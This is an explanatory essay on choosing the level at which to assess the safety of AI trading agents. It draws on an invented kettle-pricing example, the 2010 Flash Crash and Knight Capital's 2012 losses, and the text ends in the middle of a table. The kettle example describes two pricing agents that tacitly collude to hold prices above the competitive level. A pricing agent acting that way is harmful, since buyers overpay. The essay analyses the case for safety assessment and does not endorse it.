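# At What Level to Assess the Safety of AI Agents in Markets: Algorithm, Deployment or Whole Market

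## The three levels of assessment and how to choose between them

Software agents now do a good deal of the pricing, buying and selling in markets, from setting prices in online shops to placing orders on stock exchanges. In a newer kind, the LLM agent, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses actions such as placing an order, setting a price or messaging a seller. Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. But a market consists of many programs and people reacting to one another, and some of the worst outcomes, such as cartels and crashes, require more than one participant. Assessors therefore have to choose a unit of assessment, which is the thing a test or safety claim is about, with a stated boundary between it and its surroundings.

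A safety assessment can cover the algorithm alone, the deployment (the algorithm as one firm has configured and connected it), or the market system, which includes all the rival agents and the rules and institutions around them. A small invented market shows why the choice matters.

### Two sellers that pass their tests

Suppose two online shops sell kettles that cost them €10 each. Each shop sells 40 kettles a day, minus two for every euro of its own price, plus one for every euro of its rival's price. If both charge €20, each sells 20 kettles and makes €200 a day. This is the competitive price, because a shop whose rival charges €20 cannot make more in a single day by charging anything else.

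Both shops use the same software agent to set prices. When the rival changes its price, the agent copies the change. Otherwise, it occasionally raises the price by one euro, gives the rival a day to respond, and keeps the new price only if profit has risen.

A tester runs the agent against a dummy shop that always charges €20. The agent tries €21 for a day, sells 18 kettles and makes €198, which is less than it made at €20, so it lowers its price again. It passes the test because it never sells below cost, never messages its rival and doesn't sustain a higher price. Then the two shops switch their agents on. One tries €21, the other copies it, and both now make €209, so the increase stays. Prices keep rising this way until they reach €25, because profit starts to fall at €26.

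| Own price | Rival's price | Kettles the shop sells per day | The shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20 | 20 | €200 |
| €21 | €20 (the test) | 18 | €198 |
| €21 | €21 | 19 | €209 |
| €25 | €25 | 15 | €225 |
| €26 | €26 | 14 | €224 |

Buyers now get 30 kettles a day instead of 40 and pay €5 too much for each. That costs them €150 a day, plus €25 in lost benefit from the ten purchases they no longer make. The two shops together gain €50 a day. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement or any communication. The €25 price is supra-competitive, meaning it is higher than rivals would set if each maximised its own profit in a single round. The harm is emergent because it arises from the interaction of the agents and is present in neither of them alone.

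The rule is artificial, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and whether real pricing programs behave this way would have to be tested. But everything in the tester's report on the kettle agent was true.

### What each level takes in

Assessment at the algorithm level looks at one model or decision rule, apart from any particular firm or market. The dummy-shop test was done at this level, so it left out everything a shop adds when it puts the agent to work, including which competitors' prices the agent reads and how often, any ceiling on what it may charge, and the employee who can switch it off. The deployment level includes these. It covers an algorithm as one organisation runs it, with its tools, permissions, limits, staff and connections, but not what the organisation's rivals are running. The market-system level adds the rivals, the trading rules, shared suppliers, infrastructure and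 supervisors. In the kettle example, this level covers both shops, the comparison site that supplies the prices, the software firm that sold both shops the same agent, and the competition authority.

The boundary of a deployment is not always obvious. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, offer a usable test, which is whether an agent can pursue its objective even when it conflicts with other agents' objectives. A profit-maximising agent in a market can, but a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together cannot, so the smallest unit that acts independently in that case is the team. By the same reasoning, a shop that runs five pricing agents for one profit target has one deployment. Lee and colleagues add that conventional trading algorithms, which carry out strategies their owners programmed, make up a society of firms more than a society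 of agents. If that is right, much of what looks like agent behaviour on an exchange should be assessed at the deployment level.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides the levels more finely, into the single agent with its tools, local rules of interaction, groups, and whole populations. The reason for this division applies to any market-level assessment. An assessor can tell from a record of high prices that something is wrong, but not which rule of interaction produced them. Testing one agent cannot identify the rule either.

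Most current assessments look at a single model or product rather than the whole market. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) found that audits mostly examine a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build products) in isolation, or treat the finished application as a black box. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found only four with published safety evaluations specific to the agent. It also found that nearly all the products surveyed ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An assessor who looked at only one product would have no reason to notice that so many products share the same suppliers.

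### Harm and hazard

"Safe" means little until someone defines what counts as a loss. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work shaped the field of system safety, makes this definition the first step of any safety effort. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and she counts financial losses and failed missions as well as deaths.

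Four kinds of loss matter in markets. Buyers can pay too much, as with the kettles. Prices can crash or spike, so that people who happen to trade in those minutes lose money. A firm's own agent can ruin the firm. And an agent can serve its user badly, or serve some users well and leave others worse off. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents for well-resourced users that consistently take the scarce appointment slots or bidding opportunities.

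Preventing one of these problems can cause another. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes simulated markets in which LLM sellers, each acting rationally, undercut one another in a destructive price spiral. Showing the sellers more of their competitors' prices made the spiral worse. One remedy was a type of seller that keeps a price floor above unit cost. This stabilizes the market, but a competition authority might still be concerned about a group of rivals that all keep the same floor.

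A hazard is a state of the unit that leads to a loss in bad enough surroundings. Leveson excludes any state the system has to be in to do its job. Air traffic control has to have planes in the air, so her hazard is two planes closer together than the minimum separation. Likewise, two kettle agents that read each other's prices are not yet a hazard, because competition requires something of the kind. The hazard arises when each follows the other's increases so dependably that raising prices is profitable. Whether buyers then lose much depends on the surroundings, such as whether a third shop has plenty of kettles at €20.

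### Why a part has no safety of its own

Leveson's central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. She distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specification over time under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but nobody can say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant. Similarly, a gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable.

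Leveson's best example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and gave off spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software took these signals to mean the craft had landed, which is what its engineers had learned such signals meant, and shut off the engines too early, so the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and the kettle market is one too.

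Part of this argument is true by definition. If safety means the absence of losses in use, the term doesn't apply to a part that nobody has put to use. The more substantial part concerns when it is legitimate to study a system's parts separately. Leveson's conditions are that the parts have no feedback loops between them, each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and the rules for assembling them are simple. Many physical systems meet these conditions, but a market fails the first two almost by its nature, since each price is a response to other prices.

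Some systems can instead be assessed statistically, because with enough independent parts the errors cancel out. But Leveson argues that many engineered and social systems are too complex to analyse completely and too organised for averages to work. Agents built on the same three model families may well be an example, since they could all err in the same direction.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model tells two kinds of case apart.) They treat benchmark scores, alignment training and filters as improvements to components, which are necessary for responsible design but cannot establish safety by themselves. Their most useful precedent is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it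 was safe in the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody explained the differences to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A firm that connects a model to a trading account because it has a good record elsewhere makes the same inference.

The evidence in both works consists largely of disasters, chosen because they were disasters. These cases show that sound components can form a deadly system, but not how often this happens, so we cannot judge from them how much a passed component test should reassure anyone.

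### When the inference from parts to whole holds

Composition is the inference from "each part passes" to "the whole is safe", and it is sometimes valid. Computer scientists have a method for it, assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part comes with a guarantee about its behaviour that holds if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. The whole is safe if the parts' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions and together rule out the loss. The kettle test established that the agent settles at €20 if its rival's price does not move in response to its own. The tester could have written down that assumption, which the second agent violates on the first day.

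Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that composition can fail in another way, through combined abilities. Write cl(A) for everything that an agent can reach from a set of capabilities A. Suppose one rule holds, that u₁ and u₂ together yield f, where f is forbidden. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Suppose one agent has access to a client's confidential order and another has permission to trade on the firm's own account. Neither can trade ahead of the client on its own, but they can if they share what they have.

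The counterexample is deliberately small, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. To show that the structure is common, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found "both together" dependencies in 42.6% of them. Most are presumably innocent (booking a flight may need both a fare and a visa check), so the figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. The theorem also does not cover the kettle example, because either agent could charge €25 by itself, and the second agent changes only whether that price is profitable.

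Designers can also arrange a system so that safe parts make a safe whole. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that designers can loosen the coupling. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

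The same remedy would work for kettles. If the agents could not see each other's prices, and did not happen to experiment on the same day, every price increase would fail as it did against the dummy, and the dummy test would become good evidence about the market. However, a shop could no longer respond to a rival's discount either.

### The case for testing parts anyway

There is a serious case for testing agents at the component level, and much of it comes from critics of that approach. Component tests are cheap, other laboratories can repeat them, and when an agent fails, it is clear whose agent it was. Kroll and colleagues grant that narrow technical measures persist partly because they are easier to quantify.

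*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, recommends testing a system by assembling all its agents in the configuration they will run in, with their infrastructure, and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. A company can do this with its own agents, but in a market the other agents belong to competitors, who have no obvious reason to lend them and may update them the week after the test.

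Leveson says that a system is an abstraction whose boundaries can go wherever the person defining it wants. Neumann and Singh point out that an outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as a single component, while someone with internal access sees a chain of several. A critic can fairly ask how anyone could test or refute a claim about a system with no fixed boundary, because after a bad outcome an investigator can always widen the boundary until it includes a cause.

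The system usually has no owner either. In the supply chains that Neumann and Singh describe, each party sees and controls its own portion, and typically nobody sees the whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, divides responsibility for agents among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. If everyone is responsible for the market, a firm whose agent behaves badly can easily shift the blame to others.

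The evidence from AI itself is also weaker than it looks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned collectives, but it concedes that none of the studies it cites had established that the agents were perfectly aligned. A better component test might have caught the problem in those studies. Such a test would have caught it in the kettle market, because the agent raises its price to €25 in the laboratory when it is run against a dummy that copies its price.

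That last objection depends on a question about the market, because a tester would think to build a copying dummy only after asking what sort of rivals the agent will meet. The result would also be limited evidence, since the same agent harms nobody among rivals that do not copy it. The objections are right about cost and blame, but they do not show that it is enough for each part to pass its own test.

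Because the boundary of a system is a matter of choice, Leveson recommends drawing it around the conditions that somebody can control. Designers are then responsible for those conditions, and whoever controls the larger system passes requirements down to them. An analysis of a chemical plant can stop at the fence and treat the release of chemicals as the hazard, while local government handles zoning and evacuation. In the kettle example, a market-level study would identify the copying, and the authority could then forbid agents to follow a rival's price increase within a day, a rule that is easy to check one agent at a time. This restores most of what the critics value in component tests, but it works only if somebody is in charge of the larger system. There may be nobody in charge when agents trade with strangers across the open internet.

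### Four questions for every case

Leveson lists four things anyone needs to control a process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how it works, and a way to observe its state. Adapting them to markets gives four questions.

1. At which level is the hazard visible? The kettle agents' climb shows up when they run together. A programmer who read the copying rule might also have guessed it, though an LLM agent has no such rule to read.
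2. Can anybody measure it there? To call €25 too high, an assessor needs the €20 for comparison, and that takes knowledge of costs and demand which the shops have and an outsider usually has to estimate.
3. Can anybody act there? Either shop can switch off its own agent. Only the comparison site or a regulator can change what both agents get to read.
4. Is anybody accountable there? Each shop can point to a passed test and to the absence of any agreement with its rival, and the firm that wrote the software can point to the shops.

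## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investigators later obtained account-level records of every trade in the futures market where the fall began, and their official explanation did not involve a software bug.

That explanation comes from the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, wrote it jointly and released their final findings on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its central passages. All times below are New York time.

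### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

The day had started badly because of the Greek debt crisis, and by early afternoon the main share indices were already down more than 4%.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The fund used an automated program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

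Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold either the corresponding shares or shares in funds that hold them. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders, who had bought more than they wanted to keep, were selling too, and much of the trading was now these firms passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Other buyers were disappearing, and at 2:45:28 offers to buy remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's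 level.

At that moment the CME's circuit breaker, a rule that pauses or limits trading across a market when prices move too far, stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause starts automatically when the next trade would move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing fits that explanation, but we can't know whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

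Individual shares had no equivalent protection, and many kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which dealers entered because they had to quote some price, but which they did not expect anyone to accept. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. The Dow Jones index, down almost 1,000 points at its worst, closed down 348.

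Exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards, but many traders thought the choice was arbitrary. Currency markets, which had also swung wildly, had no procedure for cancelling trades, so losses there were final.

### How selling a share of volume speeds up

A limit of 9% of volume keeps the seller small relative to the market, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because volume includes the seller's own contracts and any further trading they set off.

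Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. Each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the original sale, before somebody keeps it. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + m × S).

The table shows its sales per minute for three values of m. All the figures are invented.

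| Minute | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

If buyers keep what they buy, selling settles at 989 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times (m = 5), selling settles at about 1,636. If m is above roughly 11 (1 divided by 0.09), selling never settles, because each extra contract sold in one minute leads to more than one extra sale in the next. The real program would eventually have run out of contracts to sell, and the real m must have varied from second to second. Because m depends on the other traders, nobody can find it by examining the program.

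The CME objected to the official account. In a response quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. Both figures may be right, but the second is weak evidence that the program was harmless, because a program that follows volume will look small relative to volume even if it caused much of that volume itself. In the right-hand column, the program's sales are 4% of volume in the first minute and 7% in the fifth, even though it is selling nearly six times as fast by then.

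The fund had sold a similar amount before, according to the joint report, but over more than five hours, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May the sale took about 20 minutes. So part of the hazard lay at the deployment level, in how the fund chose to configure the sale.

### What the account records show

Kirilenko and his co-authors, several of whom had worked for the CFTC, had access to the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. There was no official list of high-frequency traders, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) notes that US law does not define the term, so they sorted accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if, on the three earlier days, it traded regularly but kept its net position small relative to its volume. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries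 as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of trading on the earlier days, but they had little capacity to absorb a large sale. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Another group, which included arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference. Comparing the traders' positions with the size of the sale answers the CME better than any share of volume does, because one contract can add to volume many times while the number of contracts that traders are willing to hold stays small.

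Kirilenko and colleagues then examined how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, including price changes over the previous 20 seconds. The market makers' pattern changed as prices fell on 6 May, but the tests detected no change in the high-frequency traders' pattern. The high-frequency traders normally traded just ahead of price moves already. On the earlier days, they made 55% of the aggressive sales (those that accept an existing offer to buy) among the last 100 contracts before a price drop, compared with 34% of all aggressive sales.

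A supervisor's description of those 16 accounts on the Wednesday would still have been roughly accurate on the Thursday, the day of the crash. An alarm for unusual behaviour in any one of them might well not have gone off. The finding is limited, though, because the fall lasted about 13 minutes, which provides little data for detecting a change. Prices and holdings also affect each other, so the finding does not establish cause. The data include only completed trades.

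### Rival explanations

A record of completed trades leaves out cancelled orders, including those of Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with spoofing, which is placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to make others expect heavy buying or selling. They alleged that he had done this on many days, including 6 May, and had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and was later sentenced to one year's home confinement. His spoofing may have made a fragile market worse, but it cannot have caused the crash alone, because he had used similar methods on other days without a crash.

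Other critics dispute what the fund's program did. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, never sending orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. They emphasise a possible breakdown in the arbitrage that normally keeps the E-mini in line with a large fund tracking the same index. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal patterns of orders in the hours before the crash, which would make the fund's sale the final trigger rather than the whole cause.

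Probably no one will settle exactly how much each factor contributed. But all of these explanations require more than one participant, even spoofing, because a spoofer needs other traders to react to the false orders.

### A hazard analysis of the market

Safety engineers use a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for problems of this kind. Leveson developed it, and she and John Thomas set it out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers. For each action a controller can take, the analyst asks when that action would be unsafe, and then why it might happen anyway.

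Vecellio (2014), in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash*, applied STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, to the E-mini market. He found that traders could destabilise the market by sending an unbalanced set of orders, and that no feedback control prevented this. He also found that the CME's pause always lasted five seconds, whether or not the market had recovered. Five seconds was enough on 6 May, but the rule did not ensure that it would be. Vecellio used the E-mini to represent the whole stock market, so his analysis leaves out the worst prices of the day, which occurred in individual shares.

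The following analysis applies every step of STPA to both markets. It is an illustration, not a study by a regulator or exchange.

The first loss (L-1) is the money investors lose by trading at prices far from what anyone would have accepted minutes earlier. The second (L-2) is that investors stop trusting the market and withdraw from it.

**Hazards.** One hazard is that offers to buy run out faster than new ones arrive, so ordinary sales cause large price jumps (H-1, leading to L-1 and L-2). Another is that trading in a share continues when only stub quotes remain (H-2, leading to L-1 and L-2). A falling price is not itself a hazard, because a market has to let prices fall.

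In a diagram of the market's control structure, the SEC and CFTC are at the top and make rules for the exchanges, which accept orders and can pause trading. Below the exchanges are brokers and trading firms, which set limits on their own programs and can switch them off. The programs come next and send the orders. At the bottom is the process they all try to control, the matching of buyers with sellers. Information about prices and volumes flows back up. Rival programs are side by side because each influences the others but none has authority over them. The CME could pause futures and the stock exchanges could pause shares, but the only pause that covered both required the Dow to fall by at least 10%, and it fell about 9%.

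The handbook lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. Reversing each unsafe action gives a constraint on its controller.

| Type | Unsafe action on 6 May | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Stock exchanges do not pause a share when only stub quotes remain (H-2) | Pause a share before it trades far from its recent price |
| Provided in the wrong context | The fund's program keeps selling while offers to buy run out (H-1) | Sell more slowly as offers to buy disappear |
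| Too early, too late or out of order | The CME pauses trading only when almost no offers to buy remain (H-1) | Respond to disappearing offers as well as to price |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The CME restarts trading after five seconds, whether or not buyers have returned (H-1) | Restart only when there are enough offers to buy |

**Loss scenarios.** The fund's program kept selling into a collapsing market because it used volume to measure how much selling the market could take. Its volume figures were accurate, but volume was high partly because firms were passing contracts to one another, so better volume data would not have helped. In another kind of scenario, a good action fails to prevent the loss. The CME's pause worked in the futures market, but investors' automatic sell orders kept arriving at stock exchanges that had not paused.

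A broker can test the constraint on the fund's program in isolation by feeding the program rising volume and a shrinking number of buyers. Finding the right test for the program takes a study of the market, as with a rule against following a rival's price increases in the kettle market.

STPA identifies worst cases without estimating how likely they are, so it cannot show whether selling more slowly is worth the risk to the fund of holding its shares unprotected for longer. This analysis also benefits from hindsight, because stub quotes are much easier to list as a hazard after someone has sold shares for a penny. A fair test would apply the method to a market in which nothing has yet gone wrong.

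### Markets as systems of systems

The computer scientists Cliff and Northrop doubt that traditional engineering methods are adequate for a system as large as the world's financial markets. In *The global financial markets* (2011), a review for the UK government, they argue that the markets are an ultra-large-scale system of systems, meaning one whose parts are complete systems with separate owners and managers. Nobody designed the markets as a whole. Traders change their behaviour, some programs learn from experience, and even perfect knowledge of every part might not be enough to predict what they do together. Cliff and Northrop therefore call the Flash Crash a "normal failure", following Perrow's argument about tightly coupled systems.

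Trading firms commonly test a program on historical prices, which the program's orders cannot change. Cliff and Northrop compare this to a wind tunnel, which helps an engineer refine a car's shape but cannot be used to study traffic jams. In a test on past data, the selling program's own sales would add nothing to the volume, so with the invented figures above it would sell 900 contracts a minute for as long as the test ran.

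They propose simulating whole markets instead, including human traders and programs that adapt to one another. Researchers would run the model thousands of times with small variations, as weather forecasters do, to estimate how often something goes badly wrong. Regulators might use it to certify new trading programs before firms could run them live, as aviation authorities certify aircraft.

There is some precedent for simulating a market change in advance. Before Nasdaq switched from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to cents in 2001, it commissioned Darley and Outkin to simulate the effects. Five of their six main predictions largely held, and the sixth, an upper bound on the growth in trading volume, was still untested when they published. This is encouraging, but it covers only one rule change at one exchange. Cliff and Northrop think a suitable model might have revealed the danger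 of a large sale with few constraints, which is plausible, but they had the benefit of hindsight. They admit that people are the hardest part to simulate. A modeller would also need to know how trading programs work, and firms have good commercial reasons not to disclose that.

Cliff and Northrop also warn against relying on a market's good record. They borrow the idea of the normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and came to treat it as acceptable because nothing terrible had followed. Similarly, market participants had seen very fast price movements before 2010, and in 2008 a financial industry report had proposed wider use of circuit breakers. Cliff and Northrop argue that the US markets resisted the proposal until the crash.

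### Circuit breakers and their record

Later in May 2010, the SEC's chairman told Congress that the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. A pilot programme began in June, and new procedures for cancelling trades followed in September, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The pilot paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes, as CME Group had urged.

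These single-stock breakers reacted only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt a share. In 2013 exchanges began replacing them with limit up–limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is typically 5% either way for large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

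The system had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. It paused trading more than 1,200 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. The penny trades of 2010 did not recur, but the pauses made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. Many traders therefore held back, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The exchanges later changed the rules for reopening a share after a pause.

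Circuit breakers that stop a whole market also have a mixed record. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first week, apparently partly because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and regulators withdrew it. The US version paused trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Prices kept falling on some of those days, but the breaker is meant to give buyers time to respond, and the shares may really have been worth less.

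Cliff and Northrop had predicted such difficulties. They argued that circuit breakers change a market's behaviour in ways that nobody fully knows in advance. They also worried that traders could exploit differences between exchanges' rules. Breakers in one market do not protect another, such as the market for US government bonds, where prices swung suddenly in October 2014.

An exchange can use a circuit breaker without knowing which program caused the trouble, or whether any program is at fault. A trading firm's kill switch, which immediately stops that firm's trading, is less useful in a crash like this one because someone at the firm must first have reason to think its program is the problem.

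## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and the assessment of a deployment

On 1 August 2012 a mistake in installing software cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, more than $460 million. At the time Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Unlike the Flash Crash, which required many participants, this failure began inside one firm, which could have stopped it alone. The facts come from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

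### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller ones (child orders) and sent these to exchanges. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, which was due to start on 1 August.

The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched the function on. An order carrying the flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

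Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest it.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

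From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg sent child orders continuously, including after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but this information never reached the router.

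Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

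### Where a test could have found the fault

The new code worked on seven servers, so a test of it would have found nothing wrong. A test of Power Peg might have found the missing count, and the SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have done so. But in 2012 nobody had an obvious reason to test a function they thought they were deleting. The defect was also harmless until an order with the flag reached a server that still had the old code, so the hazard depended on how Knight had set up its own computers.

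A model of the whole market would not have revealed Knight's error either, because it would not have included the files on the firm's eighth server. The simulations that Cliff and Northrop proposed might still have shown what happens when a large broker floods exchanges with mistaken orders, and an exchange could use that to set its limits.

Someone examining the deployment could have found the fault by comparing the files on the eight servers. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have averted the whole event. Another kind of check would have limited the damage without anyone knowing about the missed server. Suppose a customer orders Q shares. Before each child order of q shares leaves the firm, a separate program confirms that

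filled + waiting + q ≤ Q,

where "filled" is the number of shares already traded for that customer and "waiting" is the number in child orders that exchanges have not yet filled. If the customer wants 500 shares, Power Peg can trade 500, and then the program blocks everything else. Knight had nothing like this. Most of its checks for mistaken orders came before the router, where there was nothing wrong with the 212 parent orders.

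However, Knight had already assessed its deployment and passed it. Before the SEC's rule on such controls took effect in 2011, compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied with the rule. Neither they nor later reviewers considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

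So the assessor's questions matter as well as the level they assess. In STPA, the hazard analysis applied above to the Flash Crash, an analyst asks whether each control action could continue for too long. For a router, this means asking whether it could keep sending child orders after the customer's order is complete. An analyst could have asked this in 2011 without knowing anything about Power Peg.

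### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers use their access. The unit of assessment is the firm's whole connection to the market, whatever algorithms trade through it.

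The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size, including those that are abnormal only when added up over a short period. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a customer's assurances. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

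Knight violated nearly all of these requirements. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff could see them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

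Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The settlement was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight lost by trading. The risk of such a loss had not made Knight check its servers, so the risk of a fine was unlikely to. The rule is therefore probably useful mainly because it specifies which controls firms should build.

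### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

EU law is more specific about tests. MiFID II, the main directive on financial markets, covers trading in which a computer algorithm determines some aspect of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) notes that software does not count if it only routes orders to an exchange. Knight's router would probably have counted because it also split the orders.

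The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The table compares some of them with the events at Knight. The last column is a hindsight judgement, since the rules came later and would not have applied to an American broker.

| Requirement | What the firm must do | Probable effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
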